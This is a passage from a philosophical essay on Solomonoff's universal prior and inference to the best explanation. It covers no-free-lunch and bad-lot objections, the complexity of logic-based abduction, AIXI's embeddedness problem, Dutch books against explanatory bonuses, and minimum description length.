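Reichenbach answered that his method would detect the success of any such rival and predict that it would continue. According to Sterkenburg, Reichenbach never made this idea precise. The mixture makes it precise by shifting weight towards whichever predictors have done well so far. On the sequence of doubling blocks, it loses no more bits in total than the program's header contains. Reichenbach's argument works only if success means finding a long-run frequency, whereas on the optimality reading success can take any form that a computable predictor can achieve.

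Calling M the best available method is still problematic because M is not computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument implies that no computable predictor could do the same job.

### The no-free-lunch objection

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results in machine learning, seem to rule out any universal method. Sterkenburg writes that people usually conclude from them that every learning algorithm must make restrictive assumptions, which help it in some situations and make it fail in others.

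Of all the binary strings of a given length that begin in the same way, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Any method for guessing the next bit is therefore right exactly half the time, averaged equally over all strings. A method that does better than chance on some strings must do worse than chance on others.

One reply is that nobody has to give every string the same weight when averaging. Doing so amounts to assuming that a fair coin produces the data, an assumption Carnap rejected because it makes learning impossible. Anyone who thinks the past is any evidence about the future has already rejected that assumption.

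The regret bound is also compatible with the count, because it guarantees only that M will do nearly as well as the best predictor in the pool, and on most strings no predictor does well. To beat the coin by 10 bits on a string, a predictor must give it 1,024 times the probability that the coin does. The probabilities that a predictor gives to all the strings of one length add up to at most 1, so it can do this for at most one string in 1,024. M does much better than the coin on a small minority of strings and, in exchange, slightly worse elsewhere. With the three headers above, M never does worse than the coin by more than 3 bits on any string.

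This answers the objection if M's merit is supposed to be optimality. Someone who claims that M is reliable still assumes that the source is computable, which is the kind of restrictive assumption the objection is about. Sterkenburg also maintains that the usual lesson holds for every method people can actually run, since all of those are computable.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these results guarantees good predictions from short data. If the right hypothesis has a 1,000-bit header and the string has only 500 bits, the bound relative to that hypothesis is useless, because a fair coin would lose only 500 bits. On the small machine, M had still lost more bits than the coin after four alternating bits. This matters for abduction, which often starts from very little evidence. The conclusion that Tim and Harry have made up rests on one report of a jog, and no theorem about long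 sequences shows that it is a good conclusion.

M also doesn't converge on every individual sequence. Sterkenburg notes that it can fail to converge to the right predictions even when some predictor in the pool does. The convergence theorem holds with probability 1, which leaves room for exceptions when the source involves chance. Sterkenburg reports that Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed such an exception, a sequence that is random by a strict mathematical standard but on which the predictions of some universal prior never converge. The regret bound doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the running balance of M's losses and gains relative to another predictor. M can keep deviating from the right probability forever if its lucky guesses make up for its unlucky ones.

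M can also predict perfectly without identifying the true hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis describes a coin that is always fair, and another describes a coin that has a 3/4 chance of landing on 1 on the first toss and is fair afterwards. If the first toss is a 1, the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the first grows by a factor of 1.5. After that, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so later tosses never change the ratio between their weights and provide no evidence about whether the first toss was biased.

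Rathmanner and Hutter would not regard this as a serious loss. They argue that, for purely practical purposes, only predictions matter, because we need them to make decisions, while scientists often revise or overturn their models. But someone who asks why the first toss came up 1 wants to know which of the two hypotheses is true. Convergence of the predictions doesn't settle that, and in this case more data from the sequence won't either.

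## Generating hypotheses: is listing every program enough?

The theorems about prediction assume a given list of hypotheses. Solomonoff's list contains every program, and the coverage claim is that it omits no hypothesis worth having. Someone using inference to the best explanation can choose only among hypotheses that people have thought of, and the best-known objection to the practice starts from this limitation.

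### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen made the objection in 1989. Broken into steps, it runs as follows:

1. Someone who infers the best explanation compares only the available hypotheses, meaning those that somebody has come up with.
2. All the available hypotheses may be false, and then even a flawless comparison picks a false one.
3. The winner is therefore probably true only if the truth is probably among the available hypotheses.
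4. We hardly ever consider every possible explanation, so the truth would usually be among them only if we were somehow predisposed to think of it.
5. We have no good reason to believe that we have this privilege.

If this is right, a hypothesis can be the best available explanation without being more likely true than false. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén gives the example of someone who hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and whose cheese disappears. This person hasn't thought of a mouse, only of an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these three explanations, but it is still very unlikely.

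Peirce would have rejected the fifth step because he credited us with an instinct for guessing right within a few tries. This instinct is the privilege that van Fraassen found implausible.

### A new theory has no prior

Bayesians face the same trouble. In the Tim and Harry calculation, the priors of the three hypotheses added up to 1. The third hypothesis, that the men were still feuding and had nothing to discuss, covered everything else that might have brought them together, and its likelihood of 0.0001 was a guess at how likely those unexamined possibilities were to do that. Suppose a friend points out that a charity may have paired the two men at random for a sponsored run. If we give this a prior of 0.01, taken from the third hypothesis's 0.85, and a likelihood of 0.5, the probability of a reconciliation falls from about 95 to about 77 per cent. Nobody has made a new observation, so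 Bayes' rule cannot have produced the change. The rule only reweighs hypotheses that already have a prior, and the friend's idea had no prior of its own until the friend suggested it.

A new theory also raises the question of how to treat old evidence. When Einstein's general relativity explained the shift in Mercury's orbit, astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory could not account for it. Intuitively, explaining the shift counts in favour of general relativity. But as the LessWrong page *problem of old evidence* points out, the observation already had a probability of 100 per cent. If P(E) is 1, then P(E | H) is also 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the theory's probability unchanged.

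Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism, which includes a catch-all hypothesis and separates new theories from it as people propose them. According to *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021), this loses the classical guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will merge with those of the true hypothesis, because people might keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to the data so far, each of which then looks better than the truth. A revised version in the same paper preserves a form of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. General relativity, for example, would get no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was known before the theory was proposed.

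With a prior over all programs, neither problem arises. If general relativity has a 1,000-bit header, it had a weight of 2^−1000 before the first observation. Each sighting of Mercury immediately changes that weight relative to its rivals', whether or not any physicist has thought of the theory. Bayesians usually deal with old evidence by pretending that every hypothesis was there from the beginning, and under this prior every program actually was. Hypotheses tailored to the data also have their weights from the start. A program that simply stores a thousand patternless bits has to be about a thousand bits long, so its initial weight is tiny.

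If some program describes the truth, the list includes that program, and the reasoner needs no special talent to think of it. The bad lot objection therefore fails at its first step.

### Replies that do without a complete list

Defenders of inference to the best explanation have looked for simpler answers. Peter Lipton proposed that we can complete any list of hypotheses by adding the hypothesis that all the others are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this addition rarely predicts anything definite. The hypothesis that neither special relativity nor Lorentz's ether theory is true would rank very low as an explanation, even if the real explanation falls under it. Dellsén makes a similar point about a ransacked house. The bare claim that nobody broke in does not explain the broken lock, so the break-in hypothesis automatically ranks above its negation. The same would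 be true of any other hypothesis that explained the lock.

Lipton also argued that the objection undermines itself. Its supporters usually grant that scientists rank theories reliably. Ranking draws on background theories, and if those were badly wrong, the rankings would be too. But scientists arrived at their background theories by thinking them up and ranking them, so they must be good at thinking up theories that are at least roughly true. Dellsén replies that this argument uses "reliably" in two senses. Scientists may well rank theories reliably by how strongly their evidence supports them, but they can do that even if their background theories are false. They have no way of ranking theories directly by closeness to the truth. When Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents, and it did not favour drift until the 1950s or 1960s.

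Jonah Schupbach instead argued that we should not blame a form of inference for its inputs, since even a valid deduction can lead to a false conclusion if it starts from false premises. But in the mouse example the premises are true. There was scratching in the wall, and the prank really is the best of the three explanations considered. The conclusion is still improbable, whereas a valid deduction from true premises always has a true conclusion.

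The remaining replies change the rule. Alan Musgrave required the best explanation to be satisfactory as well, though nobody has worked out what makes an explanation satisfactory. Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. Dellsén would adopt it as a working hypothesis to guide further investigation, which is close to what Peirce had in mind.

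Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, keeps the conclusion and tightens the premise instead. In his example, someone wakes to find a mess in the kitchen and angrily blames the roommate he has fallen out with, without considering that his other roommate might have made it. Davey regards this as a lack of due diligence. The best explanation has to beat all those that are easily available, including any that the man would have thought of in a calmer mood or could have got from a textbook or a well-informed friend. The ancient Greeks did not have to consider general relativity, because it was not easily available to them. This is a sensible standard for blaming people, but Davey's rule promises only justified belief, and he accepts that a justified belief may not even be probably true. Van Fraassen could therefore accept the rule and keep his doubt.

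### Listing and searching

Neither these replies nor the universal prior explains how to find a better hypothesis. Peirce wanted to know how people reach good hypotheses after only a few guesses. The list of all programs contains the good ones, but someone still has to find them. A computer that tested a billion strings a second would get through all 2^20 (about a million) 20-bit strings in a millisecond. It would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe, to test all 2^100 (about 10^30) strings of 100 bits, each about as long as a dozen characters of text. It would also have to ration time among the programs, because of the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt.

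Suppose the right hypothesis is one of those 10^30 strings, and someone finds it within ten guesses. Ten random guesses would include it only about once in 10^29 tries, so whatever guided the guesses had supplied about 97 of the 100 bits before the first test. In these terms, Peirce's question is where those bits come from, and listing every program does not provide them.

People generate some hypotheses by working backwards from the evidence. Adams and Leverrier used the irregularities in Uranus's motion to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be, rather than going through possible solar systems one at a time. In Solomonoff's scheme, evidence only reweighs or eliminates programs already on the list, and the general way to find out whether it eliminates a program is to run the program.

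An advocate can answer that the coverage claim is about which hypotheses ought to compete, not how to search for them, and that a correct answer to that question is worth having even if nobody can put it into practice. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it treats half of abduction, finding the hypotheses, as a matter of feasibility that the coverage claim doesn't address.

### Searching is hard even in small worlds

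The length of Solomonoff's list is not the only obstacle. Searching for explanations is hard even when the problem is finite and somebody has supplied all the ingredients. Computer scientists study such problems as logic-based abduction. Each problem has three parts: a knowledge base KB, which is a logical formula stating what we know, a finite set H of assumptions that we may make, and a set M of observations to explain. (This M has nothing to do with the universal prior.) An explanation is a set E of assumptions from H that meets two conditions:

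- KB and E are consistent, so they can all be true together.
- KB and E together logically imply M.

An explanation is minimal if it stops being one when we remove any of its assumptions.

*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Pedro, a sailor who turns up for his usual Wednesday race and finds nobody there. His knowledge base has three rules: if it is Wednesday, it is raining; if it is Wednesday and calm, there is no race; and if it is Wednesday and there is a storm, there is no race. He may assume any combination of Wednesday, calm, storm and rain, which gives 16 possible sets. An explanation must include Wednesday and at least one of calm and storm, while rain is optional, so six sets qualify. Only two are minimal: Wednesday with calm, and Wednesday with storm.

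Pedro doesn't have to check all 16. He can start by assuming everything, then drop each assumption in turn unless he needs it to derive the observation. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (Zanuttini, 2003) credits this procedure to Selman and Levesque. Pedro drops rain, then storm, and finds that he needs the other two. This works because none of his assumptions conflict. If we add the rule that it cannot be both calm and stormy, he can no longer start by assuming everything. With many such conflicts, he has to search for a combination that is consistent and still implies the observation. For 100 assumptions, there are as many combinations as there are 100-bit strings.

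Selman and Levesque proved that finding an explanation is NP-hard even if the knowledge base contains only Horn clauses, which are simple rules like Pedro's, including the one about calm and storm. NP is the class of problems whose solutions we can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. In 1995, Eiter and Gottlob proved that deciding whether an explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the general case, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. Here even checking a proposed explanation is hard, because we have to show that the observation holds in every situation that fits KB and E, and there may be exponentially many. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve all such problems without its running time growing explosively.

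*Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) describes a further difficulty that Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl found. With rules as simple as Pedro's original three, finding one explanation is quick, but deciding whether a given assumption belongs to any minimal explanation is NP-complete.

These results concern the worst cases. Schmidt and colleagues note that modern solvers can still handle questions such as whether an explanation exists, and Zanuttini lists several restricted kinds of problem that are always quick to solve. Still, the results suggest that anyone who finds explanations quickly is exploiting something particular about the problem. Whoever chose the allowed assumptions has also already done part of the abduction. If the organiser is ill and Pedro's set doesn't include illness, he has a bad lot, and no search will find the true explanation.

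### Worlds that no program describes

Solomonoff's list is far longer than Pedro's, but it has gaps too. A halting oracle is a box that takes any program and correctly reports whether it stops. No program could predict all its answers, since that program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The hypothesis that the box is always right is therefore missing from Solomonoff's mixture, and no amount of evidence can give it a positive probability, although a person who had tested the box a million times might reasonably take it seriously.

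Wei Dai's post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives two arguments that no formal prior can capture induction as we intuitively understand it. In the first, an alien claims to have a device that decides whether any statement in a certain logic is true. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong logic cannot define truth for its own statements. A prior that covers only what the logic can describe would therefore give the alien's claim a probability of zero, whereas we would give it a small positive one. Enlarging the list of hypotheses leaves a similar problem. If we allow our machines to use a halting oracle, for example, none of them can determine which machines with that oracle halt.

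Dai's second argument adapts Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" itself describes that number in under twenty words. Given any prior P and an unimaginably small probability, let x be the smallest whole number to which P assigns less than that probability. We have just described x in a sentence, so a prior that favours short descriptions ought to give x a much higher probability than P does.

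A commenter replied that Solomonoff's prior counts only descriptions that a machine can use to compute the object, and this one doesn't qualify. Dai asked how we can rule out uncomputable physics that would let somebody build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Another commenter suggested redefining "computable" in that case to include whatever the device produces. Scientists might well do that, but a reasoner with a fixed prior cannot add a hypothesis after a surprise.

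The usual defence is the optimality reading, which requires our methods of reasoning to be computable, but not the world. If they are, people who believe in the box cannot use that belief to beat the universal prior by more than a fixed number of bits.

With the halting oracle, the prior does better than this defence requires. Suppose the box goes through all programs in order, writing 1 for each one that stops and 0 for each one that doesn't. Let k be the number of the first 2^20 programs that stop. A program given k can run them all in parallel until k have stopped, then write 1 for those and 0 for the rest. It needs 21 bits for k, a few more to specify the limit of 2^20, and a fixed header, so the universal prior's total log loss on the first million answers is at most about 30 bits plus the header. Each such program is right only up to its own limit, and the mixture never contains the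 hypothesis that the box is always right, but together these programs let the prior predict nearly all the answers with confidence.

So the defence supports the prior as a predictor, but it doesn't supply the missing explanation. A person can understand the claim that the box is a halting oracle without being able to work out all its implications. If true, the claim explains why the box's answers keep turning out right, but no program in the mixture expresses it.

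### Worlds that contain the reasoner

The defence also compares the universal prior only with computable methods, but the prior itself is not computable. No program can in general work out what a person who acts on the prior's predictions will do, so a Solomonoff reasoner may lack the true hypothesis about a world that contains itself or another such reasoner. A computable approximation has a similar problem. If it runs every program of up to 1,000 bits for a million steps each, it takes far more than a million steps itself, so it cannot run a full copy of itself as one of its hypotheses.

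The difficulty is clearest in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines Solomonoff's prior with a rule for choosing the actions that promise the most reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as acting on its environment from outside. It can adapt its actions to what it observes, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy that chooses them. AIXI could learn that an anvil was about to fall on its computer, but not that the anvil would stop it from choosing actions. The obvious remedy is to apply the universal prior to the agent's actions and observations together. According to the paper, researchers usually assume that this fails, but nobody seems to have proved it or analysed the idea in detail.

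*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* elaborates on this remedy. Its hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth if the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. To meet this condition, the framework uses a reflective oracle, which answers queries about the probabilities of a machine's outputs, even when that machine consults the same oracle.

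A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction that ruled out the program Check. A machine could still ask the oracle whether the machine itself will output a 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs a 1 half the time, so the probability is 1/2 and the random answer is allowed. With such an oracle, agents of this kind can form consistent predictions about one another, and their hypotheses still include every computable universe.

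But no program can implement a reflective oracle. The coverage claim would then depend on machines more powerful than a universal computer. The list would still be incomplete, because it would leave out a box that correctly reported which of these machines stop.

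## Choosing among hypotheses: are short programs good explanations?

A reasoner with a complete list of hypotheses still has to choose among them. Someone who infers the best explanation chooses by explanatory merit, whereas Bayes' rule uses only priors and likelihoods. The weighting claim therefore raises two questions. Is explanatory merit anything more than priors and likelihoods? If it isn't, does program length capture it?

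### A bonus for the best explanation

One could give explanation a separate role by raising the probability of the best explanation above what Bayes' rule gives it. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that anyone who plans to do this will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Suppose a doctor thinks that a test has a 1/2 chance of coming back positive, and that a patient who tests positive has a 0.6 chance of having a certain disease. The disease would best explain a positive result, so the doctor plans to add a bonus and raise its probability to 0.8. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three deals, each fair by the doctor's own probabilities at the time:

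1. Before the test, the bookmaker pays the doctor £60 for a ticket on which the doctor will owe £100 if the patient has the disease. If the test is negative, the deal is off and the doctor returns the £60.
2. Also before the test, the doctor pays £10 for a ticket that pays £20 if the test is positive.
3. If the test is positive, the doctor buys back the first ticket for £80.

After a positive test, the doctor has lost £20 on the first ticket and gained £10 on the second. After a negative test, the first deal is cancelled and the second ticket is worthless. The doctor loses £10 whatever the test result, and whether or not the patient is ill. Van Fraassen concluded that a rule for rewarding good explanations is redundant if it agrees with Bayes' rule and irrational if it doesn't.

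The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms pointed out that a benefit elsewhere may outweigh a loss of this kind. For example, a rule with a bonus might assign a high probability to the true hypothesis sooner than Bayes' rule does. Igor Douven, who has defended this possibility, also argued that coherence is a property of a whole package of rules for forming beliefs and making decisions. He described a coherent package that includes a bonus. In experiments on how people revise their probabilities, he found that those who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate.

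A Bayesian can accept these findings but respond that if good explanations are true more often than someone's prior allowed, the prior was wrong. A better prior could then bring a similar gain without the sure loss.

### Explanation inside the prior

Most philosophers who want to keep both Bayes' rule and inference to the best explanation therefore try to account for explanatory merit through the probabilities that go into the rule. Peter Lipton proposed that Bayesians should use explanatory considerations to set their priors and, where necessary, their likelihoods. The encyclopedia raises a difficulty for his proposal. Your neighbour might already give the best explanation an even higher prior than you do, for no reason. Standard Bayesianism permits any coherent prior, and it is unclear what your neighbour should change to follow Lipton's advice.

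Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, regards bonuses as artificial whether they go into the prior or are added after the evidence. He instead uses explanation to decide how to apply the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle's results depend on how we divide up the alternatives. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. If we treat "on" and "off" as equally likely, the probability that the lamp is on is 1/2. If we treat the three colours as equally likely, it is 1/3. Huemer applies indifference to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. The draw causes the state of the lamp, so the answer is 1/3.

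Huemer uses the same rule to defend induction. If an unknown process produces either A or B on each trial, its chance of producing A helps to explain the outcomes, so we should spread our probability evenly over the possible chances and not over the possible sequences. After 98 As in a row, the probability of another A is then 99 per cent. Carnap proposed this probability function in 1950, and Huemer's rule adds a reason for preferring it to the fair coin. That reason fails if chances and laws merely summarise what happens, as philosophers in the tradition of David Hume believe. Individual events then come first in the order of explanation, so the rule makes all sequences equally probable and nobody can learn from experience.

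Solomonoff also applied indifference at a deeper level than the data, by making all inputs of the same length equally probable. Huemer's rule would support this if a monotone machine with random input really produced the data. Sterkenburg suggests that this is perhaps the most natural way to understand the assumption behind the prior, but it is a claim about the world that the mathematics does not establish.

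A third proposal treats explanatory reasoning as a shortcut for comparing probabilities. In *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, Dellsén describes a detective who finds a woman dead of a gunshot wound. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective considers whether the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. Suicide doesn't explain the absence of a note, which suggests a lower likelihood. Hired assassins are extremely rare, which suggests a lower prior. The detective can quickly see, without calculating anything, that the most probable of the three hypotheses is that the brother shot her. But the truth may be something the detective hasn't considered, so this comparison doesn't show that the brother probably did it. Dellsén concludes that explanatory reasoning is a guide to which available hypothesis is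 more probable, not to how probable it is.

This shortcut works only if there is a correct answer for it to approximate. Dellsén agrees with Jonathan Weisberg that the neighbour's permissive Bayesianism can't supply one, because it doesn't require priors to favour explanatory hypotheses. Rational priors must meet further constraints, and the universal prior is a candidate for supplying them.

### Explanation as irrelevant

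In "Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant" (2013), William Roche and Elliott Sober defend a more radical view. They argue that once we know the evidence, learning that a hypothesis would explain it gives us no further reason to believe the hypothesis. Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied the following year that explanatoriness is relevant.

Norton (2018), in *Inference to the Best Explanation: The General Account*, reaches a similar conclusion from scientific cases. Darwin noted that upland geese have webbed feet although they rarely go near water. Natural selection explains this as an inheritance from aquatic ancestors, whereas a defender of separate creation would have to assume some unknown reason for giving land birds webbed feet. According to Norton, scientists typically favour a theory because its rival either contradicts the evidence or needs extra assumptions that have no evidence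 of their own. On his account, background facts about the case settle the comparison, and explanation contributes nothing distinctive. Scientists then take the riskier step of committing themselves to the favoured theory, usually on the presumption that no better one exists.

Under the reduction, explanatory merit cannot alter probabilities after Bayes' rule has been applied, so the reduction depends on van Fraassen's conclusion about bonuses. If Roche and Sober are also right, there is no explanatory merit for the universal prior to capture, and the reduction would replace inference to the best explanation instead of reproducing it. If Lipton or Huemer is right, the reduction succeeds only if the universal prior's weights reflect explanatory merit. Dellsén's view suits the reduction best, because human judgements of merit could then be rough estimates of the probabilities that the universal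 prior defines exactly. But this also requires short programs to be roughly the ones that people would judge to be good explanations.

Norton denies that any single rule covers all these inferences, and he thinks Bayesian analysis has narrow applicability. An advocate of the universal prior could answer that background facts are just earlier data in the string.

### Program length and the explanatory virtues

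Scope, or how much a hypothesis explains, is captured well by program length. Suppose two sets of observations take up 1,000 bits each. Theory A has a 300-bit header, predicts the first set perfectly and treats the second as fair coin flips. Theory B has a 500-bit header and predicts both sets perfectly. Theory A needs 1,300 bits in all and B needs 500, so B ends up 2^800 times as probable.

Van Fraassen also objected that if explaining more means being more informative, a more explanatory theory cannot be more probable, because it has more ways of being false. This is right when one theory merely adds a claim to another. But every hypothesis in the mixture assigns probabilities to the whole string. Theory A treats the second set of observations as random, so Theory B competes with it rather than adding to it.

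Unification shortens a program in much the same way. A program that uses one law of gravity for both the Moon and a falling apple contains the law only once. Adding an eighth planet takes some bits to specify its mass and orbit, but saves more in encoding many years of observations of Uranus.

People mean several things by simplicity. A simple theory may be one that postulates few kinds of thing, uses easy mathematics or relies on familiar concepts. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, contrasts two explanations of rainbows. A child can quickly understand that God put them in the sky as a sign that the Flood would never return. Diffraction takes longer to explain, but it corresponds to a simpler program, because a program for the first explanation would have to describe a mind. In the dialogue, a theory's complexity also depends on how many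 types of object it has, not how many objects, so a universe with billions of galaxies may not need a longer program than a universe with one.

Yudkowsky treats program length as a correction to our intuitions about simplicity, and there is some evidence that these intuitions need correcting. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people sometimes greatly overestimate the probability of simpler explanations. Dellsén notes that many philosophers of science doubt whether simplicity is a sign of truth at all. But if program length corrects our intuitions, it agrees only partly with the judgements we call abductive.

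Causal depth fits least well. Huemer points out that a hypothesis can make the evidence probable without explaining it. A hypothesis that includes the evidence itself makes the evidence certain, but "Mars is red and the milk is gone" does not explain why the milk is gone. He argues that a good explanation must also come before what it explains, as causes come before effects and parts before wholes.

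His marble and lamp show why a prior over programs can fail to capture this. Suppose the data are a long record of colours and lamp states, and red comes up a third of the time. One program picks a colour at random and sets the lamp to match. Another switches the lamp on at random a third of the time, then chooses red if the lamp is on and blue or green if it is off. The two programs give every possible record the same probability, although the second has cause and effect the wrong way round. Only the lengths of their headers can favour one over the other, and the correct program may not have the shorter header. A record that included someone switching the lamp by hand could provide evidence about the direction of causation, but the string may not include any such intervention.

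### Two theories with the same predictions

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz held that light travels through an ether, and that moving rods contract and moving clocks slow down in ways that hide our motion through it. Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions without an ether, so no observation can distinguish the two theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of science have argued that we are entitled to believe Einstein's theory because it is the better explanation, usually on the grounds that it postulates less.

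Since the two theories always have equal likelihoods, only the prior can favor one over the other. If a program for Lorentz's theory needs 40 more bits to describe the ether, special relativity starts out about a trillion times as probable, and no evidence changes that ratio. The universal prior would then agree with the philosophers' judgment.

It is doubtful, though, that those 40 bits are needed. To calculate what observers will see, a program must use some system of coordinates. The instructions may be the same whether we call this system the rest frame of the ether or an arbitrary choice, because a program doesn't specify which of its parts are real. The problem is plainer still in the mixture form of the prior, where a hypothesis is just a rule that assigns probabilities to strings. Einstein's theory and Lorentz's assign the same probabilities, so they are one hypothesis. If they have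 different headers on some machine, the weights of those headers add up.

This does not matter to someone who only wants predictions. But we conclude by abduction that there is no ether, and the mixture assigns no separate probability to that conclusion.

The prior is more useful against scepticism. Philosophers since Bertrand Russell have argued that an ordinary external world is a simpler, and therefore better, explanation of our experiences than a deceiving demon. A program that simulated a demon simulating the ordinary world would presumably be longer than one that simulated only the world, so the prior would give it less weight.

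### A program that nobody can understand

Suppose a search turned up a 400-bit program that reproduced a century of planetary positions, but nobody could identify a planet, a force or a law in it. Such a program is plausible because, as Vitányi and Li (2008) note in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the shortest descriptions are themselves completely random. If a program contained a regularity, someone could use it to write a shorter program. The search for the shortest program therefore removes the headings, repeated patterns and meaningful names that help people read one.

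Lipton distinguished between the likeliest explanation and the loveliest, the one that best meets explanatory standards. He believed that lovelier explanations are generally likelier to be true, which on his account makes inference to the best explanation reliable. The unreadable program would be very likely under the universal prior but not lovely at all.

Its defender can reply that the fault is ours, because a correct explanation in a language nobody can read is still an explanation, and scholars may learn to read it. This is a good answer if the program's steps correspond to what the planets do. But a short program can also make correct predictions without representing the causes. For example, a program could reproduce a harbour's tide tables by adding together a few regular waves, without including the Moon or gravity. If nobody can understand a program, nobody can tell whether its steps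 correspond to the causes, and its length doesn't show whether they do.

### From a mixture to a single explanation

Abduction usually ends in a conclusion, such as that somebody had a midnight snack or that there is an eighth planet, whereas the universal prior gives a weighted list of hypotheses. Duersch and Catanach (2021) regard this as a strength. In *Parsimonious Inference*, they argue that Bayesian inference should keep many explanations, weighted by plausibility, rather than try to identify one. In one demonstration, they fitted curves to only 12 data points. Standard training methods with very flexible curves followed the points too closely and were overconfident. Their own method, which builds on Solomonoff's ideas, found much simpler curves, and when they averaged over many of these, the uncertainty grew outside the range of the data, as it should.

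The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that abduction and Bayes' rule may belong to different ways of thinking. We sometimes speak of believing something outright and sometimes of believing it to a degree, and it is unclear whether any general principle connects the two. Abduction might govern outright belief, while Bayes' rule governs degrees of belief. If so, a theory of degrees of belief would not account for outright belief.

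The obvious way to get a single answer is to choose the most probable hypothesis. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides of Bayes' rule, for hypothesis H and data D, gives

−log P(H | D) = −log P(D | H) − log P(H) + log P(D)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum of the first two terms on the right. We can interpret these as lengths in bits. This leads to the minimum description length principle, which recommends the hypothesis that minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given the hypothesis. Vitányi and Li define an ideal version that measures both lengths by Kolmogorov complexity:

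choose the H that minimises K(H) + K(D | H)

The table applies the basic principle to the small machine with three headers and gives description lengths in bits. A dash means that the data rule out the hypothesis.

| Data so far | All zeros | Fair coin | Alternate | Choice | Choice's probability that the next bit alternates | Mixture's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | All zeros | 0 | 0.18 |
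| 01 | – | 5 | 5 | Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0101 | – | 7 | 5 | Alternate | 1 | 0.90 |
| 01010101 | – | 11 | 5 | Alternate | 1 | 0.99 |

After 01 there is a tie, which Vitányi and Li break by preferring the hypothesis whose own description is shorter. From the fourth bit on, the principle identifies the pattern, as a person would. But after the first bit it selected "all zeros", which gave the actual next bit a probability of 0. Its log loss is therefore infinite, while the mixture lost only about 2.5 bits at the same step. The mixture's regret bound does not hold when a single hypothesis is used instead.

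Vitányi and Li give a milder example. A coin lands heads with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence makes the first value twice as probable as the second. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the best prediction is 4/9, the average of the two values weighted by their probabilities.

The ideal principle also agrees with Bayes' rule only when, roughly, the data look like typical output of the hypothesis. A thousand alternating bits are not typical of a fair coin. The coin gives them a probability of 2^−1000, which corresponds to a code length of 1,000 bits, but a short program can write them, so K(D | H) is small and barely counts against the coin. When the data are typical, the two methods select much the same hypothesis. Vitányi and Li also show that predicting from the shortest descriptions almost always works as well as Solomonoff's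 method, although the two are not equivalent.

Choosing the single most probable program can also lead us to reject a claim that is probably true. Suppose that seven programs, each with a probability of 0.1, include an eighth planet and differ only over its mass, while one program with a probability of 0.3 has no such planet. The most probable program has only seven planets, yet the probability of an eighth is 0.7. Adams and Leverrier concluded that a planet existed, a claim that many detailed hypotheses share. To do the same with programs, we would have to add up the probabilities of all those that include an eighth planet, which would require us to recognise a planet in a program.

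### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

Advocates of Solomonoff's method often present it as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The method favors simplicity by giving higher probabilities to strings with shorter programs, and it provably converges to the truth if the source of the data is computable. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to be part of what makes prediction succeed.

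Sterkenburg objects that the proof of success needs only domination, which any mixture with positive weights provides, and never uses simplicity. On the small machine, we could exchange the weights of "all zeros" and "alternate", so that "alternate" gets 1/4 despite its longer header and "all zeros" gets 1/32. The theorem would still hold, but the bound on regret would fall from 5 bits to 2 relative to "alternate" and rise from 2 bits to 5 relative to "all zeros".

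He adds that linking the prior to short programs is only one way of writing it. By the representation theorem, a biased coin on the input tape yields the same class of priors as a fair one. If the coin produces a 1 three quarters of the time, the input 111 has a probability of 27/64 and the input 000 has a probability of 1/64, although both are three bits long. An input's length therefore no longer determines its probability, but the predictions need not change.

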